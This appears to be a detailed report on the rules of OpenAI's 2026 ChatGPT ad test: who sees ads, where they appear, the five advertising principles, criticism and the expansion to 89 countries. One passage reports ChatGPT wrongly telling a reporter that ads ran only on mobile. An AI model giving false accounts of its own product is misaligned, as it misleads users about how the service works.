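# The rules of OpenAI's ChatGPT ad test: who sees ads, where they appear and what they look like

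## Background: ChatGPT's plans and the start of the ad test

ChatGPT is a chatbot that uses a language model to respond to messages typed by users. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it in November 2022 and kept it free of advertising for a little over three years. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to some ChatGPT users in the United States. It called the programme a test, and later also a pilot. It published rules on which accounts could see ads, which conversations could include them, how the ads had to look and what users could do about them. Several of those rules have since changed.

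CTV News reported that ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, a few weeks into the ad test. OpenAI put the number above 1 billion at the end of August in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Faisal (2026) put it at about 1.2 billion by early December in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Faisal also reported more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business customers, so roughly eleven in twelve weekly users pay nothing.

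### The plans and their prices

ChatGPT has seven plans. Individuals can choose Free, Go, Plus or Pro, and organisations can buy Business, Enterprise or Education, which is for schools and universities. In January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would test ads, Go cost $8 a month in the US, Plus $20 and Pro $200. *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) lists these prices but none for the three organisational plans.

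OpenAI first sold Go, the newest plan, in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) converted to about $4.40. It reached another 170 countries before it came to the US. Go offers ten times as many messages, file uploads and generated images as Free. Its subscribers also get a longer memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT keep details about a user between conversations, and a longer context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. In January 2026, they could send unlimited messages to GPT-5.2 Instant, one of OpenAI's models.

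Developers measure context windows in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On the day Go arrived in the US, Willison reported that OpenAI's pricing page listed 16,000 tokens for Free, 32,000 for both Go and Plus, and 128,000 for Pro. This doesn't quite match the announcement of Go, in which OpenAI said Plus had more context than Go. Plus subscribers got wider access to GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model for harder problems, along with a choice of older models and the coding agent Codex. Pro subscribers got GPT-5.2 Pro, the most powerful model OpenAI then offered, and early versions of new features.

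Free users and Go subscribers can both see ads, even though Go has a monthly fee. Plus has no ads and costs $12 a month more than Go at the launch prices.

Plus still cost $20 in December 2026, but OpenAI had changed its more expensive plans. It introduced a $500 monthly plan in September and cut the usage allowance of the $200 Pro plan without lowering its price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Two months later, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) listed a Pro plan at $100 a month.

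### The announcement and the start

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI brought Go to the US and announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would start testing ads on Free and Go "in the coming weeks". The post contained five principles for advertising, a first outline of the rules and some mock-up ads, including a labelled ad for hot sauce beneath recipes for a Mexican dinner party.

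The ads began 24 days later, on 9 February, for logged-in adults in the US on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI set out the terms in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). That page is now dated 11 August 2026 because OpenAI has added notices about later countries above the original text. Eligible users did not necessarily see ads at once. On launch day, Axios reported in *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* that the test covered "some U.S. users", and OpenAI has described the rollout as gradual in its help article for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*.

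OpenAI kept much of its January outline in the February post, including, word for word, the sentence that bars ads for under-18s and near sensitive topics. In February it also added Education to the list of plans without ads and gave Free users a way to refuse ads without paying. It said that past chats and past interactions with ads would help determine which ads a person saw. In January it had tied the choice of ad to the current conversation, although it had already promised a way to turn off personalization.

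These were the main rules at launch:

| Rule | The test on 9 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who can see ads | Logged-in adults in the US on Free or Go |
| Plans without ads | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise, Education |
| Where ads appear | Below the response, visually separate from it |
| Label | "Sponsored" |
| Number | One ad unit, meaning one labelled block of advertising |
| Exclusions | Users who give an age under 18 or whom OpenAI predicts to be under 18; conversations near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics |
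| Controls | Dismiss an ad, send feedback, see why an ad appeared, delete ad data, manage personalization; on Free only, opt out of ads in return for fewer daily messages |

The launch post sets no explicit limit on the number of ads. The table's figure of one ad unit comes from the help article, which OpenAI has kept revising since February, so it is weaker evidence for launch day than the other rows. OpenAI offered the free opt-out only "in the Free tier", contrary to Axios's report that Go users had it too. The help article confirms that a Go subscriber would have to downgrade to Free to use it.

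### Some advertising terms

An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. A click is a user's selection of an ad, which opens the landing page, a web page the advertiser chooses. A contextual ad is one the ad system picks to suit the current conversation. A personalized ad is one the system picks using other information about the user, such as past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads.

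Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a quick weeknight dinner and an ad for a meal kit appears below the recipes. The ad is contextual if the system went only by that request, but personalized if it chose a vegetarian kit because the user had mentioned a month earlier that they were giving up meat. The two ads could look identical. According to OpenAI's help article, a user who turns personalization off will still see contextual ads, and the system may still use basic facts such as language and general location.

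Advertisers can pay by impression or by click, according to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. CPM is the price of a thousand impressions, and CPC is the price of one click. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions, so an ad with 1,000 impressions and 10 clicks has a rate of 1 per cent. A conversion is a further step that the advertiser wants the user to take, typically a purchase or a registration.

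### From account to screen

An ad must pass several checks before anyone sees it. These cover the account, the user's age, the conversation, the advertiser, the choice of one ad from among its competitors, and how the ad is displayed. The report first describes the January announcement, then the checks in that order, and finally the user's controls.

The order here is a way of explaining the rules. OpenAI has not published a design showing which check its ad system runs first. Some of the order does follow from OpenAI's advertiser guide, which describes an auction that selects "among eligible ads". This implies that the system determines eligibility before it compares ads. Other steps probably happen in a different order, or long before the conversation starts.

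The account check depends on the user's plan, country and whether they are logged in. At launch, for example, a logged-in Free user in Ohio who asked for recipes could see the meal-kit ad below the response. A Plus subscriber or a Free user in France who asked for the same recipes saw no ad.

OpenAI does not show ads to users who have given an age under 18 or whom its age-prediction model estimates to be under 18. The model bases its estimate on account details and patterns of use. An adult whom it mistakes for a teenager therefore sees no ads.

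Under the placement rules, the third check is whether the subject of the conversation allows ads. ChatGPT can show an ad when a user asks for recipes, but if the same user asks about symptoms of depression, it can't show any ad, however harmless the product.

The content rules apply to the advertiser and the product, regardless of where the ad would run. For instance, OpenAI does not accept political advertising, so a campaign ad cannot appear even below a recipe. This check is the most likely to come early. In its advertiser guide, OpenAI mentions automated ad-review programs that visit the landing pages advertisers submit, and this kind of review can happen before a user asks anything.

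ChatGPT shows no ad if any of the first three checks fails, that is, if the account is excluded, the user is under 18 or the conversation is sensitive. If an advertiser fails the fourth check, another advertiser can take its place.

At launch, the system matched the remaining ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. If several advertisers qualified, OpenAI promised to show the ad most relevant to the chat first. In January, OpenAI had planned to show ads only "when there's a relevant sponsored product or service", so an eligible adult in an ordinary conversation could still get a response without ads.

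If the meal kit ad is chosen, the remaining rules require it to appear below the response, separate from it and labeled as sponsored. When it appears on the user's screen, that counts as one impression for the advertiser. The user can ignore the ad, click it, hide it or ask why it appeared.

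## How OpenAI presented its advertising plan in January 2026

OpenAI announced the ad test on 16 January 2026 in a post signed by Fidji Simo, its CEO of applications. Simo began by writing that AI was reaching a point where everyone could have a "personal super-assistant", and that who got access to it would affect whether AI expanded opportunity or reinforced existing divides. She then announced that Go was launching in the US and everywhere else ChatGPT was available, and gave its price, before turning to ads. Ads, she wrote, would let more people use OpenAI's tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". OpenAI also linked ads to access in its separate announcement of Go, where the passage on ads has the heading "Supporting accessibility with ads".

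OpenAI had sold Go without ads since August 2025, and in January it launched the plan worldwide while planning ads only for the US. Ad income could still help OpenAI keep Go cheap and the Free plan generous, but Simo gave no figures to judge this by. She did not say what a free user costs, how much OpenAI expected to earn from ads, or whether Free users would get more messages once ads began. She used the word "revenue" twice, first to rank it below user trust and then to describe a "diverse revenue model" in which ads "can play a part".

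### The five principles

Each of Simo's five principles is at most three sentences long. Some bind OpenAI more firmly than others, and an outsider could check only parts of them.

The first is "mission alignment". OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. Simo wrote that OpenAI's pursuit of advertising is always in support of that mission and of making AI more accessible. This doesn't commit the company to an amount, so it could spend a large or small share of its ad income on free access and claim to have kept the principle either way. In February OpenAI was a little more specific, explaining that ads help pay for the infrastructure that keeps Free and Go fast and reliable. Outsiders can follow the price of Go and the message limits on Free, but they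 can't see how OpenAI spends its ad income.

Under "answer independence", Simo wrote that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are "always separate and clearly labeled". Anyone who sees an ad can check the label and the separation, but influence on the answers is much harder to detect. A researcher could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the recommendations, but ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts, and the accounts might also differ in their memories or in the model they use. The comparison would miss any influence that affected every account equally, for example if OpenAI trained a model on material that favoured an advertiser. Simo did not mention training. OpenAI has said that the ad system runs separately from the model, which makes direct influence less likely, but outsiders have to take this claim on trust.

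OpenAI promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell user data to them. These promises restrict what advertisers receive, but not what OpenAI itself does with a conversation, and its system has to process what a user typed in order to match an ad to it. OpenAI later changed its privacy policy to let advertisers send it information about purchases. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, judged that the two January promises remained "intact in letter" but saw "some friction" between them and the new policy. Advertisers can check the reports that OpenAI sends them, but users have no comparable view and must rely on OpenAI's word, or on a regulator or court that can demand records.

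Under "Choice and control", OpenAI promised to "always offer a way to not see ads", including a paid plan without them. This is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can look up whether such a plan is on sale. Simo did not commit to a price for it, so OpenAI could raise the price of Plus, or put ads in Plus and leave only Pro without them, and still keep the promise. She also did not guarantee a free way to avoid ads, although OpenAI added one in February for Free users willing to accept fewer messages. Her opening line, "You control how your data is used," is broader than the two controls she then named, which were turning off personalization and clearing the data used for ads.

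Finally, under "long-term value", Simo wrote that OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. A company that sells ads usually earns more when people use its product more, because each extra message is another chance to show an ad. OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still try to increase the number of people who return each day or the number of messages they send. To check what OpenAI optimizes for, an outsider would need to see its internal targets and the results of its product experiments.

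OpenAI has offered some evidence on this last principle. In a 26 March update, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of users dismissing ads, but it did not publish the numbers or explain how it measured trust. Communicate reported that, according to OpenAI's monetization leadership, internal decisions put user trust above user value, advertiser value and revenue, and the company intends to reject ads it judges intrusive. This account fits Simo's wording, but it comes from the people whose decisions it describes.

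### Promises with and without a time limit

Some of Simo's promises about the plan have no time limit, while others apply only to the test or its first stage.

| Commitment in the January post | Wording on time |
|---|---|
| Advertising supports the mission and wider access | "always" |
| Ads are separate from answers and clearly labelled | "always" |
| OpenAI does not sell user data to advertisers | "never" |
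| Users have a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan | "always" |
| Ads do not influence answers | Present tense |
| Conversations stay private from advertisers | Present tense |
| OpenAI does not optimize for time spent | Present tense |
| Ads appear at the bottom of answers and suit the current conversation | "To start" |
| No ads for users who say they are under 18 or whom OpenAI predicts to be | "During our test" |
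| No ads near sensitive or regulated topics | "During our test" |

The difference matters most for the last three rows, because OpenAI could change those rules without breaking a lasting promise. For instance, it could move ads from the bottom of the answer to the top or the side, as long as they stayed separate and labelled. The protections for teenagers and for conversations about health or politics probably matter most for users, but unlike the promise about labels, they have a time limit.

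OpenAI never said when the test would end. In February it again used the words "during our test" when describing the two exclusions, and added that it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". In a post on 31 August, OpenAI described the programme's growth "from an early pilot to a global platform" but did not say whether the promises limited to the test still applied.

### Plans for ads that users can question

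Simo also wrote that people could soon ask an advertiser questions through the ad itself while deciding whether to buy. In a mock-up of this feature, a user asks about Santa Fe, New Mexico, and an ad for desert cottages from a business called Pueblo & Pine appears below ChatGPT's description of the city. Willison pointed out that the ad has a button marked "Chat with Pueblo & Pine". On the next screen, the text box is labelled "Ask Pueblo & Pine", and an AI-written reply asks when the user is thinking of going.

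Willison, whose biggest concern had been whether ads would affect what ChatGPT tells people, noted that the advertiser could presumably influence the replies in this second chat freely. Simo's principle of answer independence covers "the answers ChatGPT gives you", but she did not say whether that includes replies on the Pueblo & Pine screen. If it doesn't, a user could get independent travel advice on one screen and a sales pitch on the next, in the same app and in much the same style. She also did not say whether the advertiser could read what the user typed there, and a promise to keep conversations private from advertisers is hard to apply to a chat the user has chosen to have with one.

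OpenAI has since returned to the idea in general terms. In February it said it planned "new ways for businesses to interact with consumers", and at the end of August it said it would explore "more native ways" of doing so. OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "native", but in advertising the word usually describes an ad that takes the form of the material around it. The more closely an ad resembled one of ChatGPT's answers, the harder it would be to keep the ad separate and clearly labelled.

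### What OpenAI changed in February

OpenAI first planned to choose ads based on the current conversation, but before any ads ran, it added past chats and past ad interactions as a basis. The change did not break a lasting promise, because Simo's sentence about the current conversation began with "To start".

The February post has the same five headings as the January one, but some of the promises under them differ. OpenAI did not repeat that it never sells user data to advertisers, that it will always offer a way to avoid ads, or that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Under "Long-term value", where Simo had ranked trust above revenue in January, OpenAI explained how ads could help people discover products. OpenAI referred back to its earlier principles and said the test put them "into practice", so the omissions don't amount to a withdrawal, but they do make the February post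 a poor substitute for the January one.

OpenAI also made a stronger promise in its February post, which ended with a list of what "will always remain true": ChatGPT's answers stay independent and unbiased, conversations stay private, and people keep "meaningful control" over their experience. In January, OpenAI had stated the first two in the present tense. The third is vaguer than the guarantee of an ad-free plan. Guardrails against narrow ad targeting and protections against scams and other misleading ads were new subjects in February.

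### Altman's earlier remarks and the financial motive

Less than two years earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticized advertising when asked at Harvard University in 2024 whether the company would ever consider an ad-supported business model. According to SmarterX, Altman replied that he hated ads as "a personal bias" and that they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service". He said he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and thought of ads "as a last resort for us".

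Later accounts disagree about when he said this. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) gives October 2024, while SmarterX gives May. May is almost certainly right, because the DT Next essay *For whose sake* places the remark in Harvard's Memorial Church, and Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* dates his talk there to 1 May. Neither the Harvard Magazine report nor Josephy and Ravi's report on the talk for the Harvard Crimson, *'That's the Miracle'*, includes the comment on ads, so the wording comes from the later accounts, which agree closely.

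Altman had called ads a last resort, which did not rule them out. His reason is more of a problem for OpenAI than the phrase, because he had named the conflict of interest that critics would raise in 2026 and that Simo's fifth principle is meant to address. His opinion had softened by 2026. Search Engine Land quoted his 2024 statements alongside a later one, in which he thought there was probably "some cool ad product" that would be "a net win to the user", although he did not yet know what it was.

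Reporters saw a financial motive from the first day. *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted more varied sources of revenue before a possible stock market listing. Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, pointed to the enormous cost of running advanced models. She also cited a Financial Times report, based on an unnamed person close to the company, that OpenAI expected ad revenue in the "low billions" of dollars in 2026. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), linked Altman's change of mind to a projected loss of $14 billion by the end of the year, a figure from internal OpenAI documents obtained by the news site The Information.

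OpenAI's executives spoke openly about ads as a business model. On the day of the announcement, in an X post quoted by afaqs!, Altman wrote that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay" and that he hoped a business model like this could work. Five days later, chief financial officer Sarah Friar defended the plan on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that she said OpenAI needed "a strong business model" to bring AI to the wider population, and that its mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay".

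Friar links the two motives more closely than Simo did, and the motives are compatible. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI has to cover the cost of serving them another way, and ads are a common one. The argument is stronger for Free than for Go, whose subscribers pay every month and can also see ads.

Ad income grew quickly but started well below the reported expectation. At the end of August, OpenAI announced that ads had reached an annualized revenue run rate of $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. To earn even $2 billion from ads in the calendar year, OpenAI would have had to make more than four times that much a month from September to December.

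### Objections and OpenAI's replies

The technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote in *Will OpenAI Ads Click with Users?* that everything in Simo's post seemed reasonable. He thought ads had always been inevitable because a paid product can't reach as many people as a free or cheap one. Snyder reports in *Advertising in AI Chatbots* that some of the largest advertising agency groups signed up to take part.

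Much of the criticism concerned how personal people's conversations with ChatGPT are. The Tech Justice Law Project, which brings lawsuits against chatbot companies, objected on the day of the announcement. In its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI's Announcement of ChatGPT's Advertising Pivot* (2026), legal director Sarah Kay Wiley accused OpenAI of planning to "monetize users' most intimate chat data" and called this hypocritical because OpenAI had worked to keep the same kind of data from courts. She also warned about paid content inside AI answers, which OpenAI had not proposed. Her point about data does apply to the plan, because OpenAI makes money from a conversation when it uses the topic to choose an ad, even if no advertiser reads the conversation.

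Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most detailed version of this objection. On 22 January he wrote to the heads of seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI. In the letter to Altman, Markey (2026) acknowledged "important safeguards", including the position of ads below the answer. But he noted that the rule on sensitive topics covered only where an ad could appear. He asked whether an ad-free conversation with a user in crisis could still influence the ads that user saw later, and he considered such spillover "not only possible but predictable".

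Markey put nine numbered questions to OpenAI and asked for answers by 12 February. OpenAI's February post came three days before the deadline and covered some of the same topics. OpenAI confirmed that the ad system would use past chats, that ads would stay out of answers and that Free users could opt out if they gave something up in return. It did not say whether a past chat about health could influence a later ad, and the use of past chats made that question more pressing. It also did not say whether it had tested its recommendations for manipulation, or whether it would refuse commercial deals that affected how it trained its models.

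Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* points out that Microsoft already supported ads in its Copilot assistant. Markey's letter therefore overstated how new OpenAI's plan was when he called it the first by a major AI company to put ads in a chatbot.

Two days before OpenAI's announcement, as Goldman noted, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, although it already ran ads in the AI summaries in its search results. Storyboard18's *Davos 2026* (2026) described rival AI leaders at the forum asking whether ads could undermine trust in personal assistants.

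Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, went furthest. In early February, it pledged in *Claude is a space to think* to keep Claude free of ads. It argued that if a user mentioned having trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would have a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something. That example assumes that ads affect the answers, which OpenAI had ruled out. Anthropic also argued that even ads separate from the answers reward a company for keeping people in the app and bringing them back, whereas the most useful conversation may be a short one. This second argument does apply to OpenAI's design, and OpenAI's answer is its promise not to optimize for time spent.

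Anthropic had commercial reasons for its position, since it earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions. It accepted that other companies might reasonably decide differently, and said it would explain its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the choice.

On 4 February Anthropic released four commercials titled "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation", with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." It had booked two for the Super Bowl on 8 February. OpenAI began its ad test on 9 February.

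Altman responded on X that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", as Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* recorded. He said OpenAI's "most important principle for ads" ruled out exactly what they showed, and that OpenAI was "not stupid" and knew its users would reject such ads. He was right that ads within the conversation contradicted the January plan, but he did not address Anthropic's point about engagement.

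Altman also returned to the argument about access. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) quoted him accusing Anthropic of being "authoritarian" and saying that it "serves an expensive product to rich people". Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, wrote that the real betrayal was control rather than ads. In his remark about rich people, Altman ignored the free version of Claude, which Anthropic mentioned in its pledge, but Claude did have far fewer users than ChatGPT.

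Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, asked whether the company would keep to its principles over time. In her two years there, she had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models and on early safety policies. She resigned on 9 February, the day the ads began, and explained why in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

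In her essay, as reprinted by DT Next, Hitzig expected the first ads to follow the principles but worried that later ones might not, because OpenAI was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". She did not think ads were unethical. She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which had promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes, then ended the votes. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that privacy changes Facebook had advertised as giving users more control did the opposite. Hitzig also cited reports that OpenAI already tried to increase its number of daily users. If these are correct, OpenAI was pursuing a goal outside the fifth principle, which covers only time spent.

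Facebook abandoned this kind of promise, but that does not mean OpenAI will. Simo, who had helped build Facebook's ad business, rejected the comparison in an interview with Alex Heath (2026) on 11 February. She said ChatGPT's ads would look much more like Google's, which respond to what a person is looking for at that moment, and would provide a minority of OpenAI's revenue "probably forever". The January plan fits the comparison with Google well because it relied on the current conversation, but the use of past chats, which OpenAI had added two days before the interview appeared, fits it less well.

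Hitzig also disputed the choice that Simo's post and Friar's defence both imply, between accepting ads and limiting AI to people who can pay. She proposed three other ways to fund or govern wide access:

- Businesses that use AI to do work they once paid employees for could pay a surcharge that subsidizes free and cheap plans, much as US telephone companies contribute to a fund for rural and low-income households.
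- A company could run ads under a board of independent experts and user representatives, with binding authority over which conversation data it uses for targeting.
- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data. Her example was MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether to share their health data with researchers.

The second proposal is closest to OpenAI's plan because it keeps the ads and changes who enforces the rules. Hitzig contrasted it with "a blog post of principles". In the January post, Simo did not name an outside body to enforce the five principles or set out a procedure for changing them.

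## Which plans, logins and countries get ads

At launch, ChatGPT could show ads only to logged-in US adults on the Free or Go plan. OpenAI still limits ads to those two plans, but it dropped the login requirement after about two months. By early May, it was also selling ads in Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

A user who met every condition in February still might not see an ad. In the test's first week, an OpenAI spokesperson said that only some eligible users were included and that the rest would join within several weeks, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. The spokesperson also said that ads had no set frequency and would appear only when relevant. When an AdExchanger reporter asked ChatGPT why no ads were appearing, it answered that they ran only on mobile. The spokesperson said this was untrue and that ads would run on both mobile and desktop.

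PPC Land (2026) reported that by late March about 85 per cent of ChatGPT users were eligible for ads, but fewer than 20 per cent saw one on any given day. The 85 per cent probably refers to American users, because ads were still running only in the US. In the same month, Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads are showing up* described a test of 500 questions in the mobile app, in which about one in five questions asked in a new conversation brought up an ad. That rate is per question rather than per person, and someone who only wants help with an essay may go all day without a relevant ad.

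In August, OpenAI repeated in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that the Plus, Pro and Enterprise plans would remain free of ads. It did not mention Business or Education there, but its help article still listed both among the plans without ads in late October.

### Why Go subscribers see ads

OpenAI says ads on both plans help pay for infrastructure. By this account, US subscribers pay $8 a month for Go's higher limits and longer memory, and ads cover part of the remaining cost. Video streaming companies similarly sell cheaper plans with ads. OpenAI has not published what it costs to serve a Go subscriber, so outsiders can't tell whether the ads make up a shortfall or add to profit.

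The terms changed for some early subscribers after they joined. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*, published on 23 September 2026, includes India among the countries where ads had already launched. An Indian customer who subscribed when Go first went on sale there, in August 2025, therefore had about a year without ads before becoming eligible for them.

### Ways to have no ads

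Free users can remove ads by paying for Plus or Pro, or by switching to Ads-Free, a setting that costs nothing but has lower limits and fewer tools. OpenAI offers Ads-Free only on the Free plan, so Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, have to upgrade to Plus or Pro or give up Go to avoid ads.

ChatGPT also shows no ads in Temporary Chats, which don't use or update its memory, so a user can avoid ads for a single conversation by starting one.

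In OpenAI's help article, the steps for switching to Ads-Free are:

1. Open Settings in ChatGPT.
2. Select "Ads controls".
3. Select "Change plan to go ad-free".
4. Choose "Reduce message limits".
5. Confirm the change.

Ads-Free users can lose tools as well as get fewer messages, though the fourth step and OpenAI's launch post cover only messages. OpenAI's examples are image generation and deep research, which searches many web pages and writes a long report. OpenAI writes in one passage of the help article that Ads-Free has no access to tools like images, and in another that some tools "may be unavailable". It doesn't state how many messages users get with or without ads, so they can find the lower limit only by reaching it.

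A user who does reach the message limit may see a banner offering the choice to upgrade or select "Show ads". Selecting "Show ads" restores the ordinary Free plan, with its higher limits. OpenAI therefore offers ads again when the user has most reason to accept them. Users can also switch back at any time under "Ads controls" in Settings. The Ads-Free option may not appear in countries where OpenAI is not running ads.

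### Ads-Free compared with Plus

At the US price, Plus costs $240 a year and Ads-Free costs nothing. Someone who asks a few short questions a day and never makes images loses little by choosing Ads-Free. A heavier user, such as a student who already uses up the ordinary free allowance, would run out sooner on Ads-Free and might also lose deep research, so Plus may be their only practical way to avoid ads.

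Moving from Go to Plus costs a subscriber an extra $144 a year. Moving down to Ads-Free saves $96 a year but reduces the message allowance. Go launched with ten times as many messages as Free, and Ads-Free has fewer than Free, so on those terms the subscriber would lose more than 90% of their messages.

Many free users may keep the ads. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that free users preferred an ad-funded model, while paying subscribers preferred to keep their subscriptions. In one experiment, participants imagined a ChatGPT with ads and full capabilities, searched for discount clothing in a mock interface, and rated whether they would be better off with Plus at $20 a month. They were judging an imagined product and comparing ads only with a fee. OpenAI also lets Free users avoid ads by accepting fewer messages, but it has not said how many do.

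### Logged-out users

People who used ChatGPT without an account saw no ads when the test launched. In February, an OpenAI spokesperson told AdExchanger that the next round of testing would include them, but gave no date.

In April, AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* was the first to report ads shown to people who weren't logged in. While logged out, a woman who did not work in advertising had asked ChatGPT for advice on structuring her résumé. In 10 to 15 minutes, she saw ads for the design tool Canva and JobCopilot. A prompt to log in or sign up partly covered one of them.

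OpenAI had not announced the change and declined to comment on it. At the time, one passage on its website described the ads for logged-out users as suitable for all ages, while another further down the same page ruled out ads for logged-out users in the first phase of testing. In May, Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* stated as fact that US advertisers could reach people who were not logged in. OpenAI added notices about new countries to its launch post until August, but never revised the sentence below them that limits the test to logged-in adults.

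AdExchanger linked the change to a shortage of ad space. OpenAI had cut its minimum spend for advertisers from $200,000 to $50,000, but many still struggled to spend their budgets. Adding logged-out users gave advertisers more people to reach.

According to OpenAI's help article, logged-out users see only ads appropriate for all audiences, and ads with mature content go only to eligible logged-in users. OpenAI probably applies the stricter standard to logged-out users because it has no stated age or account history for them.

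### From one country to 89

OpenAI announced the first countries weeks or months before ads appeared there. It gave about a week's notice for the 31 European countries. The rollout began on the day of the announcement in the seven Asian markets added on 23 September and the 26 countries added on 21 October.

| Countries | Announced in 2026 | Ads began |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 January | 9 February |
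| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 26 March | By early May |
| United Kingdom | 7 May | 6 June |
| Japan, South Korea | 7 May | 22 June |
| Mexico, Brazil | 7 May | 17 August, or shortly before |
| 31 European countries | 18 August | Late August |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam, Taiwan | 23 September | From 23 September |
| 26 further countries | 21 October | From 21 October |

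OpenAI said ads would start in Canada, Australia and New Zealand "in the coming weeks" but gave no date. Digiday listed all three among the markets where advertisers could buy ads in early May. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a late June post by dfewer for the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, described the tests in Canada as already under way.

The dates for the next five countries come from PPC Land, which followed each launch. Its date for Mexico and Brazil conflicts with an 11 August notice in which OpenAI said ads had "now launched" in all five. PPC Land relied on OpenAI's 17 August LinkedIn post announcing that ads were live in the two countries, and on an email earlier that month telling advertisers to expect them in the coming week. The later date is better supported, although a few users in Mexico or Brazil may have seen ads before the LinkedIn post.

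OpenAI emailed European users on 15 August to say that ads would reach the Free and Go plans later that month, and published its announcement for businesses three days later. The countries included Germany, France, Spain and Italy, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* also named Ireland, Poland and Portugal, among others. Free users in France could now see ads, which they could not at launch. The total of 31 matches the 30 members of the European Economic Area plus Switzerland, the same area where OpenAI did not at first offer personalized ads.

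On 31 August OpenAI said ChatGPT ads had reached more than 40 countries, and it opened Ads Manager, its self-service tool for advertisers, across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. On 23 September it reported more than 60. A month later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89.

The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026) reported that 14 of the 26 countries added in October were in Latin America. These included Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Peru, according to a Reuters report that 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026). The 26 also included Nigeria, South Africa, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Pakistan.

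The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave the new total as 83 countries. This looks like a mistake, because the same article put the September total at 63, and adding 26 makes 89.

OpenAI introduces ads gradually, so some eligible users in a listed country may not see them yet. Ads can also appear in a country before local businesses can use Ads Manager to buy them. In the UK, the gap was 16 days, and advertisers had to go through OpenAI's sales team, an agency or a technology partner until it ended. Mexican and Brazilian businesses could use Ads Manager from the day OpenAI announced that ads were live in their countries.

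### Revenue, advertisers and the case for expanding

According to PPC Land, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters in March that within six weeks the test had passed $100 million in annualized revenue, or about $8 million a month. By the end of August the rate was ten times as high. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* quoted Colin Fleming, an OpenAI marketing executive, as saying that ad revenue had grown more than 25 per cent since the beginning of that month.

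Digiday cited a far higher estimate in the spring from the research service AdClarity, which put average spending on ChatGPT ads at about $109 million a month between the launch and early May. That was almost certainly too high, because OpenAI did not report even $83 million a month until the end of August. Digiday also reported that OpenAI had forecast $2.5 billion in ad revenue by the end of 2026.

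The number of advertisers rose fastest after Ads Manager opened in more countries. The Information reported 20,000 in late August and more than 100,000 on 21 October. OpenAI said in October that over 100,000 advertisers "have run campaigns on ChatGPT", a cumulative count that would include a business that tried one small campaign and left.

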